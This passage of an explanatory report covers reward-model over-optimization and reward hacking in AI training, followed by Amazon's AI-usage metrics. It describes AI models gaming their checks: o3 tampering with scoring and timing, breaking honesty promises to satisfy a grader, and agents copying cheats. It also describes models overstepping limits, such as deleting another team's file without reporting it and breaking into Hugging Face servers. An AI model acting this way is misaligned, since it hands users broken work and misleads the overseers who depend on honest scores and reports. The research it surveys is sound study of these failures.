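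Here α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's flaws pull it back down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are approximately:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
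| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better than the highest-scoring of six, and the highest-scoring of 24 million is no better than an answer picked at random. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think every increase had helped.

The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The last row of the table is far beyond anything they tried.

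Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which falls more gradually after the peak. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for the other.

The bell-curve noise discussed earlier would shrink the gains but never reverse them, so the decline shows that the reward model's errors were of a different kind. The researchers attribute it mainly to extremal failure, which occurs as the main model's answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on.

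The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiment does not measure any difference between its choices and theirs. People judged the 2020 summaries, however, and the same rise and fall appeared.

### What later research confirmed and changed

The curve appears with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls when several different reward models pick the best of n answers.

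This problem has also affected a major commercial model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, shows the score from a helpfulness reward model rising while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline as a winner's curse. The top answer's score, like the top bid at an auction, is often an overestimate. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true score in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

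Experiments show this variety. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that a program has to cross. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but its true score stayed near zero throughout because the proxy was a poor one that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon.

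Better graders help, as the OpenAI experiment suggested. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with another AI model checking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak grader, results on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, they were still improving at the end of training. But even with the stronger grader, AI judges that did not have the list preferred the original model's answers overall. A stronger grader applies the criteria more accurately, but this doesn't help with qualities the criteria leave out.

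A grader's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared AI judges of short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the main model with the higher peak gold rating.

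Their results also show how much a gold model can miss. In one run, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of the main model began with the same line, a repetition that a reader would notice after two or three stories.

The 2022 experiment left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tackled this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

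√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks a decline. Since logarithms grow slowly, adding comparisons raises this limit only a little. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on best-of-n sampling and an idealized version of training, so it still needs a test on models in real training.

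### Stopping early

The proxy score doesn't show when quality has peaked, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's score was highest at or very near the end, even in runs where quality had stopped improving long before.

Karwowski and colleagues worked out a rule that needs only the proxy and a limit on how wrong it can be. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions in the space of possible behavior. If the angle between the two directions is zero, all behavior ranks in the same order under both rewards, while at 90 degrees, pursuing one reward does not increase the other.

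Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is under 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to turn to follow it. Each turn takes training further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly, and the new path may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy's direction is at most θ degrees away from the true goal's, and training is moving at φ degrees to the proxy's direction. The angle between training and the true goal could then be as much as θ + φ degrees, and once that sum passes 90, the true reward may be falling. The sum passes 90 when the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls to half its maximum.

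The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as going further could hurt any true goal within the limit, even if going further would still help most of the possible goals. The rule also fails if the proxy is worse than the developer assumed, and for a large language model nobody knows the angle.

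Developers therefore rely on judgment and outside tests. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Outside tests have a weakness too, because a developer who saves many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test result is optimizing for that test to some extent.

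### Penalizing distance from the starting model

The other common remedy is to subtract a penalty during training:

training score = proxy score − λ × KL divergence

A larger λ keeps the main model closer to its starting point, where the reward model is more accurate. In the OpenAI experiment, however, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting point was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

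*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. A model can then earn a high average score by giving a few wildly overrated answers and behaving normally the rest of the time.

For example, suppose the starting model gives an answer scoring above t with probability 1/t², a heavy-tailed distribution. If training raises the chance of an answer above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average score rises by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If training instead raises the chance of an answer above a million to one in 100,000, the average rises by at least as much, at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. The KL penalty is then almost zero, and the extra points may reflect no improvement.

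When the tail is light, raising the average score by favoring extreme answers requires a large KL divergence. If the probability of a score above t is e^−t, adding 10 points this way requires a divergence of about 10, however extreme the answers are. Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty works if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. In that case, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

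"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two public reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores were rare. That is reassuring, but according to the paper, errors and quality are probably related in practice, so its guarantee that the penalty works for light-tailed errors may not apply. It concludes that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Capping the reward would rule out this particular failure, since no answer could then earn an enormous score.

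The penalty can also hold back real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, the weakest gave the highest gold rating. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Ackermann and colleagues say some recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks that a fixed rule can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. They propose steering training away from solutions where a small change in the model makes a large difference to the score, and report better results than with the penalty.

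Both remedies leave the proxy as flawed as it was. Asking people to compare the main model's newest answers and retraining the reward model on their judgments would improve the proxy but cost more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that repeating this process slows the decline, but each new round helps less.

### Optimization pressure at Amazon

At Amazon, the pressure depended on how much employees wanted a high rank and how easily they could raise their counts. Nobody has measured a comparable curve there, and doing so would require a record of useful work at several levels of pressure. Closing KiroRank resembled early stopping, but without that record nobody can tell whether useful work had already peaked.

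## AI models that learn to satisfy the grader instead of the task

In the over-optimization experiments, models drifted toward answers that a flawed reward model overrated. A model that can run programs and open files can get a high score more directly, by tampering with the check or bypassing it. Evaluators have caught several recent models doing this. In some cases the same model, when asked, correctly answered that its plan went against the user's intent.

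Reward hacking means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. It differs from an honest error, such as misreading a task and writing a faulty program, because it depends on the test. If the developers replaced the check, the old hack would usually stop working, while the faulty program would still be faulty. The distinction can be unclear in practice. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which OpenAI's o3 model wrongly assumed that the answers to programming-contest questions were stored somewhere it could access, and wrote code to read them. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit looked like something the model had picked up by cheating in training.

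Reward hacking also differs from obeying a wasteful instruction. Some Amazon employees told agents to do unnecessary work, and as far as anyone has reported, the agents did it as told. The employees were the ones gaming KiroRank, which credited them and gave the agents no score of their own to raise. An agent would have been reward hacking if, for example, an employee had asked it to repair a program and it had switched off the test that showed the fault.

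### How passing tests can replace solving the problem

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write software that works. Nobody can inspect millions of programs, so the developer uses automated tests to judge whether they work. In one task, the model has to write a program that sorts customer orders by date, and the tests run it on ten sample lists.

1. The model attempts the task many times.
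2. Most attempts are real efforts at a sorting program, and many of them fail on at least one list.
3. In a few attempts, the model writes a program that just returns the expected answers for the ten sample lists. It would fail on any real customer's orders.
4. The tests compare only the outputs, so these attempts get full marks.
5. Training makes the steps in every passing attempt more likely next time, including the steps that led to the fake program.

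This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its weakness, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, is that only the final result is checked, so training reinforces a result reached by cheating as strongly as one reached by doing the work.

A hypothetical example shows how fast the habit can grow. Suppose 1 percent of attempts cheat at the start, cheating always passes the tests, and real efforts pass 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that training makes each kind of attempt's share of the next round equal to its share of this round's passing attempts.

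| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 5 | 86% | 89% | 3% |
| 6 | 97% | 98% | 1% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see excellent progress. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows fivefold each round because cheating passes five times as often. On an easier task, where honest attempts pass 90 percent of the time, cheating would still make up less than 2 percent of attempts in round 6. Cheating therefore has its biggest advantage on tasks the model can barely do. The example leaves out that training normally improves the honest attempts too, which would slow the spread of cheating.

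Biologists have a formula for this kind of selection, the Price equation. In its simplest form, applied to the example, it is:

change in the share of cheating = covariance of cheating and reward / average reward

In round 1, dividing the covariance (about 0.0079) by the average reward (0.208) gives a rise of 3.8 percentage points, as in the table. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a toy simulation, using a trait that was correlated with good actions but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. A model that never tries a cheat therefore can't learn it this way, which is one reason developers care how often cheating occurs early in training.

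Real models also learn this habit. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire gave models math puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, so the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can teach models to cheat, but not how often large models do.

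### What METR found in 2025

Before o3's release, METR tested it on HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of tasks in software development and AI research. o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST and roughly 30 percent on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually did so in every run. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned that, and tampered with the timing so that its program seemed almost instantaneous.

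The difference between the two sets of tasks is hard to interpret. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software.

METR probably missed some cases of cheating. It inspected suspiciously high scores and had another model read through the runs. On runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods together found five cases, only two of which appeared in both sets of results.

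METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

METR also tried instructing o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat. This made almost no difference on the task METR chose, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, the model cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. METR also admits that the scenario was contrived enough for the model to notice.

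People who took METR's tests could earn money for a high score, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. That doesn't show that people are more honest, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model can learn to cheat without forming beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), uses "reward-seeking" for a model that does form such beliefs and adjusts its behavior accordingly.

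Reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers will do the same things. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.
2. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
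3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.
4. They subtracted one copy's rate of broken promises from the other's.

The documents had to describe a grader whose wishes conflicted with another party's. When documents in early trials described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in behavior didn't show whose wishes the model was following.

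The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task and 24 percent when it supposedly rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points.

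The late version already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before training on any of the documents. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the copy whose documents described a grader that valued honesty. That copy became much more honest, apparently because honesty now seemed likely to be rewarded.

A second set of tests makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb documents better. Højmark and colleagues invented preferences about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured whose preference the model followed across 14 coding evaluations. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents attributed conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

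The researchers also tested the method on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, that they had trained to satisfy the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each copy was trained to satisfy. A version trained to reward-hack shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

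These numbers apply to coding tasks and to unreleased versions of o3, so they don't show how the public model behaved. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one party. But a fixed habit of cheating doesn't easily explain a 78-point gap, since both copies began as the same model and faced the same task.

### Why varied training might favor the grader

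Training a model on many kinds of task may encourage reward-seeking, even though it seems like a good way to prevent narrow tricks. If there are 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick on only one kind but reinforces working out what the grader wants on all 100. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reasoning about reward prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

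A toy model can't establish that this happens in practice. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organization Redwood Research, offers a way to find out. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They want to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject with measurements, so that developers can identify and change the pressure that produces a bad trait.

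### Whether cheating spreads

A model that cheats on programming tests is mostly a nuisance, but the problem would be more serious if learning to cheat also changed how the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* is a main source for the claim that training on open reward hacking makes a model behave worse on prompts unlike those in its training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence for this claim and for a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which changes the wording of the instructions during training. If the instructions permit reward hacking, a model that does it is following them, so training no longer rewards disobedience. The model may still hack the reward, but it will misbehave less in other situations. According to Højmark and colleagues, later work found that some undesirable effects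 can still spread.

A more recent Anthropic experiment suggests that the damage can have limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many kinds of graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

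The two Anthropic results conflict on how far the harm reaches, possibly because the models or their training differed. The Hacker Opus result fits well with what Højmark and colleagues measured, since a model that follows its grader should behave differently when a grader seems to be present. A developer who tests for bad behavior only in ordinary conversations could therefore miss the problem.

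Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Teammates shared a record of their work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

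Most agents still copied a teammate's cheat when Vaid changed only its label, from accepted to rejected. When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34 percent still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

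Vaid decided what each agent saw, so the results show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. The agents knew which tests their work had to pass, and agents that can't see the tests may have less to copy.

### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The table also includes some rates from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

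| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates range from about one run in 125 to more than three in five. Some of the strongest models have the lowest rates, so building a capable model does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

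The rates aren't comparable with METR's figures for o3, because Gray Swan counts more kinds of conduct. In one of its scenarios, an agent has to free up storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent reached the stated goal by crossing a boundary, which is very different from rewriting a scoring program.

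A cheating rate is also a proxy, and developers have good reason to lower it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model could still notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can overstate bad behavior as well as understate it. Models with better test results also tended to behave better in real use. That supports using such rates to compare models, but not treating 0.8 percent as a forecast of what users will see.

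Højmark and colleagues found the same problem in their own work. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward it for doing so.

### How employees and models compare

Employees who padded their token counts knew that the work was useless, since they had chosen it for that reason. In at least some cases, models have a similar awareness. When o3 answered that its plan went against the user's intention, it showed that it could recognize the conflict, but an answer given afterward doesn't prove that this recognition affected its decision. The late version of o3 that broke its promises provides better evidence, because its written reasoning often stated the choice between being honest and satisfying the grader before the model acted.

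Padding AI usage and cheating a grader both harm someone other than the cheater. Amazon paid for its employees' tokens, and someone who relies on a model's fake program is left with software that doesn't work. A model's cheating can also harm outsiders, whereas the known harm from padding stayed within Amazon. In the summer of 2026, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests worked out how the answer keys to their tasks were generated, and some then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hindustan Times, about 1,200 agents were involved in the wider episode.

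Such cases are rare among the complaints that users post online. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in any way, and an AI classifier labeled 217 of them as reward hacking. Across all the reports, about 79 percent involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4 percent involved severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster or a funny story than about a small annoyance. The collection also excludes fake programs that nobody has noticed yet.

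Amazon employees and models in training differ most in how they can object. An employee could ignore KiroRank, complain to a manager or talk to a journalist, and several did talk to journalists. A model can't opt out of its task. It can write that the task is impossible, but a check that only runs tests, like the one in the sorting example, gives an honest admission the same zero as a broken program. Developers could fix this by rewarding accurate reports of failure.

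The Amazon employees who admitted to cheating did so anonymously, but METR found that o3 usually described its cheating methods plainly in its output. METR warns that this openness may not last. If developers penalize a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. METR prefers using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them.

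Researchers have tested whether gaming one measure leads AI models to other misconduct, but nobody has tested this with employees at Amazon. No report suggests that people who padded their token counts also falsified anything else. Padding may have spread among colleagues because they were competing for rank. Cheating also spread among Vaid's agents, but they copied cheats just from seeing them, so the cause was probably different.

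### Do models want the score?

Employees had recognizable reasons to want a high rank, but it is much less clear that a model wants anything. Training changes a model's parameters after a high score but doesn't give it anything to enjoy or spend. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. It had learned to cheat earlier and carried the habit into a new setting. A trained model keeps such a habit after training ends, whereas an employee who padded their usage for a badge has no reason to continue once the badge is gone.

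Critics of attributing motives to models argue that reward selects behavior without becoming a goal. Højmark and colleagues accept part of this argument. Crediting Turner (2022), they agree that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal notion of reward. Similarly, in the table of cheating rounds, cheating takes over because it passes the tests more often, whether or not the model cares about passing.

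METR also raises the possibility that a model treats some tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This is plausible for tests of hacking skill, but less plausible for the runs in which METR had told o3 not to cheat.

The experiment with the invented documents gives the best reason to think the behavior is more than a habit, because the late version of o3 behaved differently when its beliefs about the grader changed. But Højmark and colleagues claim only that the behavior depends on those beliefs. Their definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and they would behave differently once no grader had power over them.

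## Amazon's replacement measures and whether they are harder to game

Amazon was already counting more than tokens while KiroRank was running. In late April 2026, about a month before the ranking closed, Business Insider reported on an internal document describing how Amazon's retail division tracks AI use in some 2,100 engineering teams. The document's writers named Goodhart's law but still told teams to set adoption targets.

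### The retail division's goals

The division wanted 80 percent of its engineering teams to become "AI-native", meaning they use AI throughout their work, and about 60 percent were by February, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. This goal is separate from the target for 80 percent of developers to use AI each week. The division also expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold. Amazon's senior leadership group followed the results.

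Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) lists four of the measures:

- Weekly deployments per engineer. A deployment puts new or changed software into use.
- Monthly active users of the AI tools.
- Net promoter scores, a common gauge of satisfaction. People rate how likely they are to recommend a tool, and the score is the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics.
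- "Value Deriving Events", which count how often engineers use an AI tool to generate something or give feedback.

Despite its name, a Value Deriving Event records activity. Neither article mentions a check on whether the output was good, so an agent that drafts unwanted designs would presumably raise this count as easily as a token total. Counting monthly users is much safer because a single use is probably enough to count, as with the weekly target.

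Engineers had complained about central mandates, unclear measures of success and having to report their own progress. The division responded by replacing manual reports with automatic tracking. That makes it harder to misreport what a team did, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing pointless work.

The release goals are the most at risk of being gamed. A team that has to triple its number of releases may find it easier to change what goes into each one than to work three times as fast.

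### Normalized deployments and feature velocity

When KiroRank closed, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was increasingly relying on a measure called "normalized deployments". Amazon has not published the formula. The Decoder describes it as a measure of useful AI-generated code, and Tilo writes that it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Neither explains how Amazon decides what is useful.

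Seven (2026), in *When the Agent Games Your Metric*, calls normalized deployments Amazon's replacement for KiroRank and "one organization's first guess". Seven used to run Amazon's AI coding assistant, so his view carries some weight, but the measure seems to be older than the leaderboard's troubles. Bethany Otto, a program manager at Amazon, presented "normalized production deployments" at a company conference in 2025, according to the automatic transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. They were part of a broader measure:

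cost to serve software = cost of building and supporting software / units of software delivered to customers

Each team chooses the unit that suits its work, such as a deployment for a small online service or a completed pull request for a mobile app. Jim Haughwout, the vice president responsible for Amazon's developer tools, reports in AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience* that the cost per unit fell by 15.9 percent in 2024, while weekly deployments per developer rose by 18.3 percent.

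In *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, a June 2026 Amazon post, Swami Sivasubramanian, a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, describes normalized deployment velocity as the number of features a team deploys per sprint (a short planning period), adjusted for historical baselines. This is the clearest hint about what "normalized" means. On the simplest reading, a team that goes from 10 features per sprint to 20 scores 2, and a team that goes from 40 to 60 scores 1.5.

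These accounts disagree about whether the measure depends on AI use. Otto and Sivasubramanian describe a measure of what teams release, regardless of who or what wrote the code, while press reports describe one that counts only code written with AI. Amazon's own accounts are more detailed and probably more accurate. A measure that counted only AI-written code would also have an obvious flaw, since an engineer could raise it by having an agent make small edits that are quicker to type by hand.

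In October Marc Brooker, a vice president and distinguished engineer at AWS, told CNBC that the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to software in use, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Counting only successful changes is a higher standard than counting every change released, but Amazon has not said how it decides whether a change succeeded.

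### What it costs to inflate each measure

Nobody has reported that Amazon employees game these measures. The table lists ways in which they could.

| Measure | A way to raise it without useful work | Cost to the person doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Open the tool once a month | Almost none |
| Value Deriving Events | Have an agent write drafts nobody needs | Almost none |
| Satisfaction scores | Give a good rating to please a manager | Almost none, though a bad tool may stay |
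| Deployments per engineer | Split one change into several | Extra tests, reviews and releases |
| Normalized deployments | Split changes more finely than in the baseline period | The same, and more splitting once the baseline rises |
| Feature velocity | Launch trivial features, or one product in several parts | Real work on each launch, in view of managers and customers |

One way to inflate a deployment count is to split a single change into several deployments. For example, an engineer adding gift wrapping to an online checkout could deploy the work all at once or in four parts, for the database, the price calculation, the button and the packing label. If each extra deployment takes half an hour of testing and review, raising the count from one to four takes the engineer and a colleague an hour and a half. Padding token use takes one instruction to an agent and no help from a colleague.

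An engineer who splits one pull request into four also has to wait in the queue four times. AWS cites an analysis by LinearB, a vendor of engineering statistics, which found that half of 8 million pull requests sat idle for more than half of their lifespan.

Some splitting of pull requests is good practice, because a small change is easier to review and undo. Splitting becomes wasteful when the pieces make no sense on their own. A target for pull requests doesn't always lead to splitting. The firm that He and colleagues studied had such a target, and its median pull request grew.

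Agents will probably make it easier to split a change into several deployments, since they can divide it, write the tests and describe each part. Otto expects AI maintenance systems to create millions of additional software changes, which Amazon will need to release without manual steps. Once no person has to look at a routine release, a deployment count could become almost as easy to inflate as a token count.

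Comparing each team with its own past helps somewhat, because nobody has to outdo a colleague who pads their numbers. Otto argues that this comparison creates "an interesting resistance to Goodhart's law", because it doesn't matter whether a team is fast or slow to begin with. Splitting changes into smaller ones also stops raising the score once the baseline includes it. A team that splits every change in two scores 2 against its old baseline, but only 1 against the new one. To score 2 again, it would have to split each change into four.

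The drawback is that a very good year makes the next one harder. A team that expects its baseline to move has a reason to hold back some releases, or to work slowly while Amazon is setting the baseline.

Emergency repairs can make a team look more efficient. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* reports that teams whose on-call engineers received more urgent alerts had a lower cost per deployment. Alerts often lead to repairs, which count as deployments. Amazon's researchers doubted that this work was the most useful to customers. A team that releases a fault and then fixes it makes two deployments instead of one.

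Amazon had faulty releases in March. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents on its retail website in a single week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed changes made with AI as a factor in a series of incidents, and Amazon then deleted the reference. This is weak evidence about the cause, but a plain count of deployments would not have fallen in any case.

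Amazon's developer-tools team therefore pairs its cost figure with what it calls tension metrics, which should get worse if teams gain speed by being careless. One is the number of high-severity tickets, which report serious faults. This is an advantage over KiroRank, which had no such check as far as anyone has reported. But the ticket count rises only when software breaks, so it would not reveal that someone had split one change into four harmless parts.

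### The October memo

The Indian Express reports that Amazon's engineering leaders sent a memo to software engineers in September and published it on October 27. The memo explains a new guideline for the engineer's role, which focuses on impact on customers, the business and the team. The leaders decided not to define good AI practice because they thought any definition would look outdated within a year.

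They would prefer to judge everyone by long-term outcomes, but they give three fair reasons why this is hard: outcomes can arrive late, are difficult to measure, and are hard to separate from other trends. If an engineer speeds up the checkout in October and sales rise in November, the cause may be the faster checkout, a discount or the holidays. Amazon has also tried adding up the minutes each new tool saves, but Otto said the total often came to more than 100 percent of the available time.

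Some parts of Amazon have used input metrics, such as tokens and adoption, or throughput metrics, such as code changes and reviews. Terkowitz calls them "deeply flawed" mainly because they are disconnected from what matters. That criticism also partly applies to the newer measures. Deployments are closer to the customer than code changes, but counting them still measures throughput.

The leaders warn of harm if anyone uses these metrics "as a target instead of a measure". Chasing tokens raises costs, and chasing lines of code makes software more complicated. This warning is hard to reconcile with their advice that engineers may use the metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers, because an engineer who believes a number affects their career will treat it as a target.

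Managers are to examine both ends of the distribution of AI adoption. At the 90th percentile, they should check whether delivery has grown along with use. This check could expose padding, because pointless tasks run up a large bill without increasing what an employee delivers, but a strong engineer who also pads would pass.

Asking why the bottom tenth use AI so little is sensible, but it gives low users a reason to inflate their usage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflates their token use for this reason and has no interest in the leaderboard. The engineer asks AI about things already in the documentation and has it prototype features they never intend to build. Everyone can meet a fixed minimum, but there is always a bottom tenth however much everyone uses AI, so one person can get out of it only if someone else drops in.

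The memo describes it as "a finding, not a failing" if AI doesn't help with an employee's work, and tells the employee to document the reasons and inform their manager. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, asks whether an engineer who reports such a finding will end up in the percentile that managers are watching. Amazon could resolve this by excluding documented cases from the low-use group, but the published accounts mention no such rule.

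### From a correlation to a judgment about a person

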